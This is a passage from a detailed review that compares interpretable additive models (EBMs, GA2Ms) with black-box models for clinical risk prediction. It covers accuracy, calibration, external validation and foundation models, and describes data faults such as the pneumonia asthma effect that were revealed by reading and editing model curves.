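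Şakiroğlu and Çolak report calibration only for the EBM. Its raw probabilities were poor, with a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) of 0.218. Giving every patient the overall admission rate of 40.5% would have scored 0.241. They then applied isotonic regression, which replaces predicted risks with the rates observed among patients with similar predictions, without reversing the order of any two patients. The Brier score fell to 0.185, and the calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.98.

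The correction adds a step to reading the model. A doctor who adds up the heights of the curves gets the uncorrected risk and needs one more curve to convert it to the corrected risk.

The outcome is also a staff decision rather than a fact about the patient's health. Some inputs count the drugs staff had already dispensed in the department, and these counts may reflect a plan to admit. Without those inputs, the EBM's AUROC was 0.809.

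### What a gap of 0.004 means for patients

An AUROC difference of 0.004 means the black-box model correctly ranks four more out of every 1,000 pairs of one admitted and one discharged patient. Converting this gap into missed patients makes it easier to relate to a hospital's work.

At the cut-off that Şakiroğlu and Çolak chose, the EBM flagged 25,343 of the 31,388 admissions and raised 16,091 false alarms. If each model's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one for admitted patients and one for discharged patients, the EBM would catch 81.3% of admissions with that many false alarms, close to the actual 80.7%. Under the same assumption, a model with histogram boosting's AUROC would catch about 180 more admissions, or about six more in every 1,000, with the same number of false alarms.

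The choice of cut-off matters far more. Şakiroğlu and Çolak's EBM flags patients whose predicted chance of admission is at least 35%. With a cut-off of 20%, it would catch about 3,700 more admissions and raise about 9,700 more false alarms.

A higher AUROC does not guarantee fewer missed patients. Predicting two hours after arrival instead of at arrival raised the EBM's AUROC by 0.012, three times the gap between the models. False alarms fell by 2,323, but missed admissions rose by 709, because the study used a separate cut-off for each time point and the later one was stricter.

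If the predictions were used to plan beds, 180 admissions out of 77,481 visits would probably not justify giving up a readable model. If the outcome were death at home after a wrongful discharge, the same number would be a serious reason to use the opaque model.

### Earlier comparisons

The first medical results for these models were even more favourable. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reported that their GA2M for pneumonia had a higher AUROC than a random forest, which averages many large trees. For 30-day hospital readmission, their GA2M performed about as well as LogitBoost, a form of boosted trees.

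Later comparisons on intensive-care data found larger gaps in accuracy. Chang and colleagues mainly studied how the curves of different GAMs disagree, but they also measured accuracy on ten datasets, six of them medical. Agarwal and colleagues used one of those datasets, MIMIC-II, in the paper that introduced NAMs.

| Outcome | Additive model | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | GA2M 0.858 | Random forest 0.846 | −0.012 |
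| Readmission | GA2M 0.783 | LogitBoost 0.784 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC-II deaths, Chang | EBM 0.834 | Random forest 0.860 | 0.026 |
| MIMIC-III deaths, Chang | EBM 0.812 | Boosted trees 0.820 | 0.008 |
| MIMIC-II deaths, NAM paper | EBM 0.835, NAM 0.830 | XGBoost 0.844 | 0.009 |

The MIMIC-II figures that Agarwal and colleagues label as areas under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUCs) are almost certainly AUROCs. Only about 12% of the patients in that dataset died, so a PR-AUC of 0.83 would be extraordinary, and the paper's figure for the EBM is within 0.001 of the AUROC that Chang and colleagues found. Read as PR-AUCs, the figures would make these models seem far better at identifying dying patients than they are.

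The gap of 0.026 on MIMIC-II is the strongest evidence in this table for London's argument that choosing the simpler model harms patients. By the same bell-curve estimate, with false alarms for 20% of survivors, the random forest would catch about 75 of every 100 deaths and the EBM about 70. That difference is too large to dismiss for the sake of readability. But in the NAM paper, XGBoost, which usually performs well, was ahead by only 0.009 on the same data, or about two deaths in 100 by the same estimate. The two papers may have split and prepared the records differently. Both compared ways to fit GAMs, so adding pair terms might also have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

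Random forests do not reliably outperform additive models either. In Ontario, a random forest had a lower AUROC (0.921) than plain logistic regression.

### Tests at other hospitals

A model that a hospital buys has usually been trained on patients from elsewhere. The Ontario and Boston studies do not test how accurate models are in that situation, because their test patients came from the same health system or hospital as their training patients. Studies that do test models at new sites mostly use logistic regression as the interpretable model, so they provide only indirect evidence about EBMs. Logistic regression is the least flexible additive model, so where it matches boosted trees, a well-fitted EBM should be nearly as accurate as they are.

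In several of these studies, logistic regression matches the opaque models. *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio* describes models trained to predict sepsis deaths using 3,637 patients from eICU, a database covering many US hospitals. On 3,300 patients in Boston, the AUROC for death in hospital was 0.723 for both logistic regression and a random forest, and 0.711 to 0.716 for two kinds of boosted trees.

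*Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* shows XGBoost losing its advantage over logistic regression on outside patients. XGBoost's AUROC was 0.819 on its training patients, 0.753 on other patients from the same source and 0.728 on outside patients. Logistic regression had a lower AUROC on the internal test, 0.743, but the same AUROC on outside patients, 0.728. Boosted trees can fit details that hold only for the training patients, which raises their training score.

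Models that rank patients equally well can differ in calibration. *TyG-CVAI for identifying hyperuricemia* reports models that predict high uric acid levels, developed in the Chinese province of Shandong and tested in Jiangsu. In Jiangsu, the AUROCs were all between 0.72 and 0.74. The calibration slope was 0.97 for penalized logistic regression but 0.80 for XGBoost, whose high predicted risks were too high and low ones too low. A random forest had the opposite fault, with a slope of 1.32.

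Infection after heart surgery is an exception. *Development, validation, and clinical evaluation of a machine-learning based model* reports AUROCs on external data of 0.96 for XGBoost and 0.82 for logistic regression. If both figures are reliable, no hospital should choose the logistic regression. But XGBoost reached 0.94 with only nine features, of which the most important was an inflammation marker measured on the third day after surgery. Nine curves would be easy to read, and an EBM fitted to those features would show whether XGBoost's advantage comes from nonlinear effects of individual features, which a GAM can represent, or from complicated interactions, which it cannot.

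*Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*, a study of sepsis with kidney injury, reports a less convincing exception. Logistic regression scored slightly higher than a random forest on the internal test (0.745 against 0.729), but the random forest scored much higher on outside patients (0.885 against 0.767). Models normally do worse on outside patients. The random forest's rise of 0.16 suggests that these patients were much easier to tell apart or that something differed between the two datasets, and the result would need explaining before anyone relied on it.

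Gaps in accuracy also appear in very large datasets. *The Use of Machine Learning in Emergency Care Units*, a review, describes a study that predicted first emergency admissions among 4.6 million people in England. On external data, the AUROC was 0.826 for boosted trees and 0.788 for Cox regression, the standard linear model for the time until an event.

*Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* reports that an EBM scored 0.864 and boosted trees scored 0.765. The study had 39 participants, all from one centre. The 95% confidence interval for the EBM runs from 0.736 to 1.000, which includes scores below that of the boosted trees. The paper calls its results exploratory, and they should not count as evidence about which kind of model is more accurate.

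### General benchmarks

Medical studies usually cover one dataset, and some teams tune their models more carefully than others. Large benchmarks reduce this variation. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned the models extensively, using 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

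"No strict trade-off" means that an interpretable model is not necessarily less accurate than an opaque one. It can still be less accurate on a particular dataset, and a hospital only needs to consider accuracy on its own data.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benchmark, with 216 datasets, but compares interpretable models only with one another. It therefore cannot show how much accuracy a black box would have added, though it can help in choosing which interpretable model to try first. The EBM was clearly the best of nine methods at predicting numbers. The results on the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome are more relevant here, because clinical risk prediction is usually a yes-or-no problem. On those datasets, the EBM scored slightly better than logistic regression, small decision trees and four other methods, but the scores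 overlapped heavily.

Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which classifier would perform best from features of the dataset, such as its size, number of columns and balance of outcomes, but they mostly failed. A hospital therefore has to fit several models to its own data rather than choose one from benchmark results on similar data.

The datasets also had no missing values after cleaning, unlike hospital records, and this difference could change the ranking. Billa and colleagues deleted columns with more than 30% of values missing, and then every row that still had a gap. This removed little, because most of the datasets were already complete. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well models handle missing values, which are common and informative in hospital records, like the unmeasured PF ratios in MIMIC-II.

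The study's main classification score was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one cut-off. A model can have a high F1 score even when its predicted probabilities are badly wrong. The researchers also computed Brier scores, which depend partly on calibration, but these did not rank the models any more clearly.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers that tested both GAMs and neural networks, on 430 real datasets in total. Neither was consistently better on the three most common performance measures, including AUROC. Most of the networks had simple, older designs, and few of the papers compared GAMs with newer ones.

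### Where the gap should widen

A GA2M can lose accuracy by being additive only if risk depends on combinations of features that it leaves out, either pairs that the program did not select or combinations of three or more features. Medical tables seem to contain few strong effects of this kind. Adding pairs barely raised the AUROC of the pneumonia model or of the EBM for Koike's diabetes data. In Ontario, CatBoost could combine up to six features in each tree, but its AUROC was only 0.002 higher than that of an EBM limited to pairs.

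These results come from tables with one row per patient and columns that someone has already chosen. The raw record is a sequence of thousands of dated events. Reducing it to a row of summaries, such as the highest heart rate or the number of visits in a year, loses the order and timing of those events. Researchers have therefore trained large networks on the sequences themselves. Like a language model, such a network is first trained on many patients' records without targeting a particular outcome, and is then adapted to one prediction task.

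The clearest gain is in predicting cancer. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) compares two neural networks, CEHR-GPT and MOTOR, with XGBoost on 26 types of cancer. When XGBoost used only diagnoses, both networks predicted cancer better three years ahead than XGBoost did one year ahead. When XGBoost also used medicines, procedures and demographic data, CEHR-GPT's three-year predictions were about as good as XGBoost's one-year predictions, and MOTOR's were still better for many cancers, including breast, lung and pancreatic cancer.

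Two extra years of warning would be a large benefit, and the case for a black box is much stronger here than in Ontario. The networks probably did better because they used the sequence of events and what they had learned from other patients. Additivity does not explain why the simpler model did worse, since XGBoost, a black box that can represent any interaction, also did worse than the networks. An EBM given the same table as XGBoost would presumably have fallen behind too, because it would have lacked the same information.

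Pretraining on patient records does not help with every prediction task. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) uses a patient's latest result on a laboratory test as the baseline for predicting the next one. It cites evidence that this rule beats both networks trained on patient records and GPT-4o, a general language model. The rule is a linear additive model with one feature.

Pretraining does not remove the need for patients with known outcomes. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) describes NEP-8B, a language model trained to predict the next event in a record. Its C-index, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.577 after adaptation on 100 examples, 0.581 after 1,000, 0.717 after 5,000 and 0.810 after 20,000. These results suggest that a hospital with a few hundred cases of a rare disease would gain little from the model.

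One would also expect a wide gap in accuracy on free text and waveforms, because they have no ready-made columns for an additive model to use. So far, the additive models for admission notes and infants' breathing have shown only modest losses in accuracy.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes models that predict death within 30 days using data from the first six hours in intensive care. They reached an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.793 for SAPS II, which used a full 24 hours of data. Adding radiology reports and ECG measurements to the ordinary record brought no measurable improvement. However, the ECG machine had already computed these measurements, so the study leaves open whether a network could find more in the tracing itself.

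### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, such as the TabPFN network that Jia and colleagues used to choose pairs for EBMs, can also predict patients' risks directly. *TabArena* (2025), a general benchmark with 51 datasets, found that foundation models for small datasets did at least as well as boosted trees.

Opaque models usually have only a slight advantage over linear models on medical data. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports results for logistic regression and TabPFN on nine small or medium-sized medical classification datasets. TabPFN had the higher AUROC on seven, but the two models were within 0.016 of each other on eight of the nine. The exception was a kidney dataset, where TabPFN scored 0.818 and logistic regression 0.688. The linear model had the smaller error on two of three further datasets with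 numerical outcomes.

The gap of 0.13 matters more to the patients it affects than the eight near-ties do. It also shows why a hospital that hopes to use a readable model should still fit a black-box model, since otherwise nobody would know how far the logistic regression fell short. The comparison does not show whether a GAM would have closed the gap.

Foundation models can also perform worse than boosted trees on larger hospital datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) reports that XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.819 on MIMIC-III and 0.792 on eICU, compared with 0.792 and 0.759 for TabPFN-3. The comparison may understate TabPFN-3's performance, because the researchers mostly switched off the averaging over several predictions that these models normally use.

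The main experiment replaced parts of the networks with a simple linear calculation. Keeping only one of TabPFN-3's 24 main processing blocks lowered its AUROC on MIMIC-III by 0.009. This suggests that most of a deep network's depth is unused on a table like this. It does not show that the data are additive, because the remaining block and the layers before it can still combine features.

### Calibration with few patients

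In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known. Real records show only whether each patient had the outcome, so they cannot be used to measure how far a predicted risk is from that patient's true risk. Ebrahim compared three foundation models, a spline GAM, boosted trees and several forms of logistic regression, judging the results by rules registered in advance. The reference model was FLIC, a logistic regression that has a penalty to keep the weights moderate when there are few events and a constant that makes the average predicted risk match the observed rate.

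With 200 training patients, the GAM was the worst model. Its predicted risks were off by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the scenario, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for FLIC. It was the worst even in scenarios where the true risks were made up of smooth curves, the form a GAM assumes. Fitting a curve requires estimating several numbers, while a straight line requires one, and 200 patients with an event rate of 10% provide only about 20 events, which is too few to estimate them all well. Ebrahim did not test an EBM, so the result applies directly only to spline GAMs.

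The newest version of TabPFN matched FLIC within the registered margin in 44 of 48 main scenarios and was better in the other four, which all had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. Even 3,000 patients were often too few for any method. At that size and an event rate of 3%, FLIC, TabPFN and a third model, Mitra-v2, estimated risks close to the truth by the study's criteria in only 35% to 50% of the training samples.

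Ebrahim also tested models on real patients from a population with a different event rate, and none performed well. In a stroke trial, 80% of the training patients died or became dependent, compared with 55% of the test patients. The average calibration error of FLIC and the foundation models was 20 to 22 percentage points. All the accuracy gaps between models in this literature are small compared with that error.

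Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the error to between 1.4 and 2.3 points. This method multiplies each patient's predicted log odds by one number and adds another, both fitted to the local outcomes. With too few patients, it can increase the error. In a simulated scenario with no change in population, recalibrating TabPFN on 100 patients raised its error from 1.5 to 3.5 points.

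This repair leaves an additive model's plots readable. Multiplying the total log odds by 0.8 is the same as multiplying every value in the curves and heat maps by 0.8, and the added number only changes the constant. The hospital can redraw the plots with the new values, and they will again show exactly how the model computes a patient's risk.

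## Problems in medical data found by reading the curves

Researchers have found several problems in medical data by reading the curves of additive models, which accuracy comparisons don't reveal. Some come from how hospitals record the data, and others probably come from successful treatment.

### The asthma rule

Cost-Effective HealthCare (CEHC) funded the 1990s pneumonia project, which aimed to test a risk model in a clinical trial. The team trained neural networks and a program that learns if-then rules. Caruana recalls that one of the rules the program learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

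The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the lower risk for asthma patients in the data was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. The data are therefore confounded by treatment. They reflect the risk that remains after treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without it.

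The explanation is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it because none of the 46 features in the 2015 dataset records admission to intensive care. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) points out that with such a variable, a model could have linked asthma to intensive care and intensive care to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues present the explanation as fact in their 2015 paper, but in Caruana's later account the doctors said only "probably".

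The team knew it could correct the networks by retraining them without asthmatics, removing the asthma feature, or relabeling every asthmatic in the training data as having died, though relabeling would confuse needing care with dying. None of these corrections would have removed faults that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have recommended sending them home.

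The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma effect, but the weight on asthma was easy to see and to change from negative to zero or positive. The story therefore supports using readable models in general, but gives no reason to prefer a GAM to logistic regression.

Two decades later, the pneumonia GA2M also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted a GAM to the same pneumonia records and found that the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

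By those figures, a patient who would otherwise have a 10% risk has a risk of about 8% with asthma or lung disease and 7% with chest pain. Shifts this small would change the admission decision only for patients near the cut-off. The real error could be much larger, because an asthmatic's risk at home might be far above 10%. Asthma, lung disease and chest pain are yes-or-no features, so a logistic regression could have shown these effects too.

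### What a curve adds to a weight

The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model is a better argument for GAMs. Predicted risk is high for rates of 10 to 30 beats a minute and 125 to 200, but flat from 40 to 120. This odd shape led Caruana and colleagues to check the data, and they found no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because 0 was entered whenever the rate was normal or had not been measured.

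A single weight for heart rate would not have shown that normal rates were recorded as 0. Separate weights for several ranges would not have shown it either if the zeros had been grouped with the normal values. Because the model has no training data around a healthy patient's actual heart rate of 80, a hospital using it would first have to convert normal rates to 0.

The BUN curve has a similar feature. Most patients have a BUN of 0, which means staff did not order the test or assumed a normal result, and the model lowers their predicted risk. Doctors probably skip the test for patients who look well, so a zero reflects a doctor's impression of the patient. If a hospital began testing everyone, that information would disappear and the model would become less accurate, even if the patients were the same.

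### Editing a curve

A GAM's curves are easy to edit by hand because the program stores each one separately and adds up the results. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves in a web browser without writing code. Users can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, or set it to zero. They can also make the selected part rise throughout or fall throughout while changing it as little as possible.

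Three side panels are meant to prevent careless edits. One recalculates the model's accuracy after every change, for all patients or for a chosen group. Another shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. The third keeps every version of the model, with a note on the reason for each edit. The user has to confirm all the edits before saving.

Working with a physician on their team, the researchers tried the tool on the pneumonia model. They raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients, since they had no good evidence that the oldest patients were at lower risk. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, a disproportionate number of them women. They also replaced a sudden rise in risk at about age 86 with a gradual one from 81 to 87, and set asthma's contribution to zero. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues,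 2021), an earlier paper on the tool, gives asthma's original contribution as about −0.2.

The edit for patients over 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000. The change is small because the edit affects so few people, and it does not show whether the edit was right. For asthma, a correct edit would lower measured accuracy, because the asthmatics in the test data had received prompt care too. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as secondary and want to measure how edited models perform in use.

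Setting a curve to zero may also leave part of the fault in place, because other features can carry the same signal. Suppose that prompt care lowers the log odds of death by 0.4 for asthmatics, and that staff record wheezing for every asthmatic and nobody else. A program that cycles through the features in small steps will give each feature about −0.2. Setting the asthma curve to zero then removes only half the effect.

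Removing asthma from the data and refitting would be worse, because the wheezing curve would take on the full −0.4 and no plot would show asthma. Real features overlap less than this, but the pneumonia data do include wheezing and chronic lung disease as well as asthma. Caruana therefore advises keeping suspect features in the data and editing the fitted model. Whoever edits it still has to check the curves of related features and any heat maps that include them.

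Anyone who edits the model must also choose a new value, which cannot be estimated from the records because they cover only hospital inpatients and so include no asthmatics treated at home. A value of zero gives asthmatics the average contribution, although the doctors believed that they were at higher risk than average. The table shows how different values would change the predicted risk for a patient whose risk would be 10% with a contribution of zero.

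| Contribution of asthma | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| −0.2 (as fitted) | 8.3% |
| 0 (as edited) | 10.0% |
| +0.2 | 11.9% |
| +0.5 | 15.5% |

If the cut-off for admission were 11%, the edited model would still send this patient home. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative and say that further experiments are needed to see whether it goes far enough. Editing removes an obvious error, but the model still estimates risk for patients who were treated, not the risk they would face without treatment.

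The physician also edited a second model, which predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis. Predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104 °F (about 39.4 to 40 °C), perhaps because doctors first wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were, but kept a plateau in the curve for breathing rate because moderately fast breathing in children often comes from asthma or a chest infection rather than sepsis. Another doctor could reasonably have made a different judgement about either feature.

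### Filled-in values and blood-pressure dips

The drop in risk at a PF ratio of 332 in MIMIC-II is among the most convincing examples, because anyone with the data can confirm that the patients at that value are the ones whose missing measurements were filled in.

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) proposes correcting this kind of problem by adding a large number to every filled-in value before fitting an EBM, so that these values lie beyond all the measured ones. The plot then has two separate parts, one for patients with a measurement and one for those without. For the PF ratio, this would stop the model from giving patients with a true ratio of 332 the low risk of untested patients.

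The same plot can help with more advanced ways of filling gaps, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other features. These methods spread the filled-in values across the whole range, so they may not produce a spike. They can still change the curve, and a reader who saw only the combined curve could not tell which part of it came from real measurements.

The evidence is weaker for another feature of the MIMIC-II curves. Chang and colleagues found that risk dips near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. They suggest that doctors use these round numbers as treatment thresholds, so patients just above one get more aggressive care and die less often than patients just below it.

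A simulation in the same paper suggests that the dips at 175 and 225 in the real data may come partly or wholly from the fitting method. Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' features but generated new outcomes from a model with smooth curves. The tree-based GAMs still showed a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225, although the true curve had neither. Treatment records could help settle the question by showing whether doctors treat more patients above these values.

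### How a treatment threshold bends a risk curve

Lengerich and colleagues looked at treatment records. They assumed that doctors often begin a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, and that this number may not be the best threshold. If so, the threshold's effect should be visible in the curve of observed risk.

In an invented example, a patient's risk of dying without treatment is 5% for each mg/dL of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, and with treatment it is 15% at any creatinine level. Treatment therefore lowers the risk for patients above 3 mg/dL. In the table, one hospital treats everyone at 4 mg/dL or above. Another gradually increases the share of patients it treats, from none at 3 mg/dL to all at 5 mg/dL.

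| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk without treatment | Observed risk, strict threshold at 4 | Observed risk, gradual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3.5 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 16.9% |
| 4.0 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| 4.5 | 22.5% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 5.0 | 25.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

With the strict threshold, observed risk climbs to almost 20% and then falls suddenly to 15% at 4 mg/dL. With gradual treatment, the risk curve forms a hump. In both hospitals, some patients between 3 and 4 mg/dL die because they did not get a treatment that would have helped them. If doctors set the threshold too low and treated everyone from 2 mg/dL, risk would jump from 10% to 15% at that point, because in this example treating people too early harms them.

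Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases like these by combining four assumptions about what treatment does, such as flattening the risk or lowering the measurement itself, with strict or loose use of a threshold. Every odd shape that resulted was either a jump or a reversal, where risk starts to fall although the patient's condition is getting worse.

They then wrote a test for each shape. To test for a jump, the program replaces the step with a straight line between the neighbouring cut points and calculates

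T = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the line

A large positive T means the step fits the patients' outcomes better. To test for a reversal, the program looks for a peak, where the curve's slope changes from positive to negative. It ignores valleys because they usually mark the healthy range, as with body temperature. Refitting the model on 100 random resamples of the patients shows how stable each result is.

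Chang and colleagues' simulation casts doubt on the jump test. If tree-based GAMs can draw steps where the true relationship is smooth, a false step may still fit the patients used to draw it better than a straight line does. The paper's main text gives no false-alarm rate for smooth data, which would show how serious this problem is. Resampling helps with noise from small groups of patients, but it would not remove false steps that the fitting method produces in every refit.

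In the pneumonia data, which come from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, risk rises steeply as BUN goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL and then levels off until 80. Risk also jumps when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. It goes down when creatinine is above 5 mg/dL, a level at which the kidneys are failing badly. The BUN pattern is sharper in men than in women, which the researchers took to mean that doctors followed the threshold more strictly for men. This is a guess, since the paper shows no treatment data for these patients. The measurements come from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some may already reflect treatment.

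### Three versions of MIMIC

Lengerich and colleagues next compared intensive-care patients in MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which together cover many years of care at one Boston hospital. The oldest version has 24,509 hospital stays and the newest 76,540.

Some odd shapes in the risk curves faded in later versions of MIMIC. In MIMIC-II, risk rose sharply between blood urea nitrogen (BUN) levels of 20 and 35 mg/dL, but BUN later had much less effect. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also became smoother, though a rise at 80 remained. The researchers attribute the changes to better care.

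The curves could also have changed simply because the models adjusted for different risk factors. The researchers used any factor that was available in at least two of the three versions, so one version may have lacked factors that the other two had.

The sodium curve kept its odd shape in all three versions. Predicted risk rises as sodium goes above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, as doctors would expect, but starts to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. In MIMIC-IV, patients at 150 were also more likely to receive water and electrolytes. Whatever the cause, ranking patients by these predictions would give some of those with the most abnormal sodium a low priority.

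The creatinine reversal became stronger between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. In MIMIC-IV, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then drops sharply. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very ill patients, rises steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that dialysis and closer monitoring have made patients with the highest creatinine levels safer, and that using dialysis and monitoring more widely might save patients with lower levels.

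The treatment records make this explanation more credible than the one for the blood-pressure dips, but they do not fit it perfectly. Dialysis use is already rising at a creatinine of 3 mg/dL, where risk peaks. The paper also describes risk as lower at very high creatinine than at healthy levels, and it is hard to see how dialysis could make patients safer than people whose kidneys work.

Patients with very high creatinine may differ from those with moderately high levels. People who have been on dialysis for years can have very high creatinine and come into intensive care for an unrelated, treatable problem. A creatinine level of 4 in someone whose kidneys worked last week may be a sign that several organs are failing. If the patients differ in this way, risk would fall at high levels even if starting dialysis earlier helped nobody. Some of the risk from kidney failure may also appear in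 the BUN curve instead of the creatinine curve.

Lengerich and colleagues call for prospective studies before anyone draws a causal conclusion, because old records only partly contain the reasons doctors chose particular patients for dialysis. A trial could assign similar patients with a creatinine of 3 to 5 mg/dL to earlier or later dialysis and compare their deaths. It could also count complications and costs, which a curve for the risk of death leaves out. The curves are useful for deciding which trial to run, but changing a treatment threshold because of them alone would be a mistake.

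### A model with 4,456 terms

All these discoveries depended on someone looking at the right plot. The pneumonia model has 56 plots, which a team can read in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, including test results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. The model has 4,456 terms, so reading every plot would take 74 hours at one minute each, and few people would still notice a small dip by the end.

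The researchers therefore examined predictions for three patients, showing the six terms that raised each one's risk the most. The first patient, whose predicted risk was 93%, had been in hospital 19 times in the past 12 months. Four of this patient's six terms counted hospital visits over different periods, and the other two were for large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

But the six terms explain only a small part of the prediction. They add up to 1.49 in log odds, while getting from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.95. Adding only these six terms to the average gives a risk of about 30%. The rest comes from many smaller terms that the display leaves out. Caruana and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, which is still a lot to read at a bedside.

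A list of the terms that raise risk the most also leaves out the kind of fault that made the pneumonia project famous. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, so it would rank near the bottom of an asthmatic patient's list, outside the top six. Sorting the terms by overall importance does not solve this either, because a term that affects only patients with a rare disease can be dangerous to them but have little effect on the model's accuracy.

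Software can do some of the reading, since the tests for jumps and reversals would run as easily on 4,456 terms as on 56. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) proposes giving the curves to a large language model. The researchers asked GPT-4 to find surprising patterns in the pneumonia model's creatinine curve, and it suggested that the model might have learned something inaccurate because few patients had very high levels. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the fall in risk at high creatinine to effective treatment. Both explanations are plausible, and the curve alone cannot show which is right.

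### Whether a black box would have shown the same faults

There are now several ways to find out what a neural network has learned. The simplest is to take many patients, change one feature, such as asthma, and record how the predictions change on average. Doing this for every value of a feature produces a partial dependence plot, which looks much like a GAM's curve.

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) compared such methods on a neural network trained on the pneumonia data. The best curves came from an additive model fitted to the network's predictions. It reproduced those predictions with a typical error of 0.35 in log odds, compared with 0.47 for partial dependence plots and 0.46 for curves made from SHAP values. All the methods captured the general trends, but partial dependence and SHAP missed details.

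In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a network on breathing rate and blood oxygen values that experts had grouped into ranges. They then fitted their additive model to the network's predictions, using the original measurements as inputs. The additive model's curves showed steps at the edges of the ranges, even though its inputs did not include the ranges. The method could probably also find a sharp drop like the one in the PF ratio, if the network had learned it.

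Black-box models seem to learn the same faults. The 2021 paper on GAM Changer reports that the fall in risk after age 100 also appears, but is harder to detect, in XGBoost and random forest models of the pneumonia data.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that outsiders can find faults in a black box. Liu and Yang trained eight models, including neural networks, boosted trees and EBMs, on data from a large stroke trial. They made 24 copies and planted one fault in each: a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, a known risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step with no medical basis. The language model GPT-6 Astra could only send invented patients to each model and see the predictions. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits. A short program written for the purpose found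 all 24 faults.

A reversed risk factor is the same kind of fault as the asthma effect. GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the eight reversed factors, the smallest, whose effect went from 0.29 to −0.29. The asthma effect was even smaller, at about −0.2, so GPT-6 Astra might have missed it too. The purpose-built program would have caught it, because it reports any factor on a list of known risks that lowers the prediction on average. Asthma would have had to be on that list, but any of the project's doctors could have added it.

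The test was easier than a real audit in some ways, because the instructions named the three kinds of problem and most of the planted faults were large. GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that were minor or did not exist. Of the reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because they described steps too small to count as problems.

Audits of the EBMs produced the most reports, an average of 22.5 each, because EBM curves consist of steps. Someone reading an EBM's plots directly would see the same steps and have to decide which ones matter. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models, but only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

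A team with a neural network and modern tools could therefore likely find the effects of asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease without fitting a GAM. The team would probably also find the odd heart-rate curve, and a histogram of heart rates would show the missing values without any model.

A GAM keeps a clearer advantage when a fault has to be corrected. Liu and Yang planted faults by adding a number to the model's log odds for certain patients, and a hospital could correct a neural network in the same way. If a GAM without pair terms has an asthma term of −0.2, adding 0.2 for everyone with asthma cancels it exactly, because the term is the same for every patient with asthma. In a neural network, the effect of asthma may be −0.5 for one patient and +0.1 for another. Adding 0.2 would cancel the average of these two effects but leave −0.3 for the first patient and +0.3 for the second.

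## Mathematical limits on what a curve means

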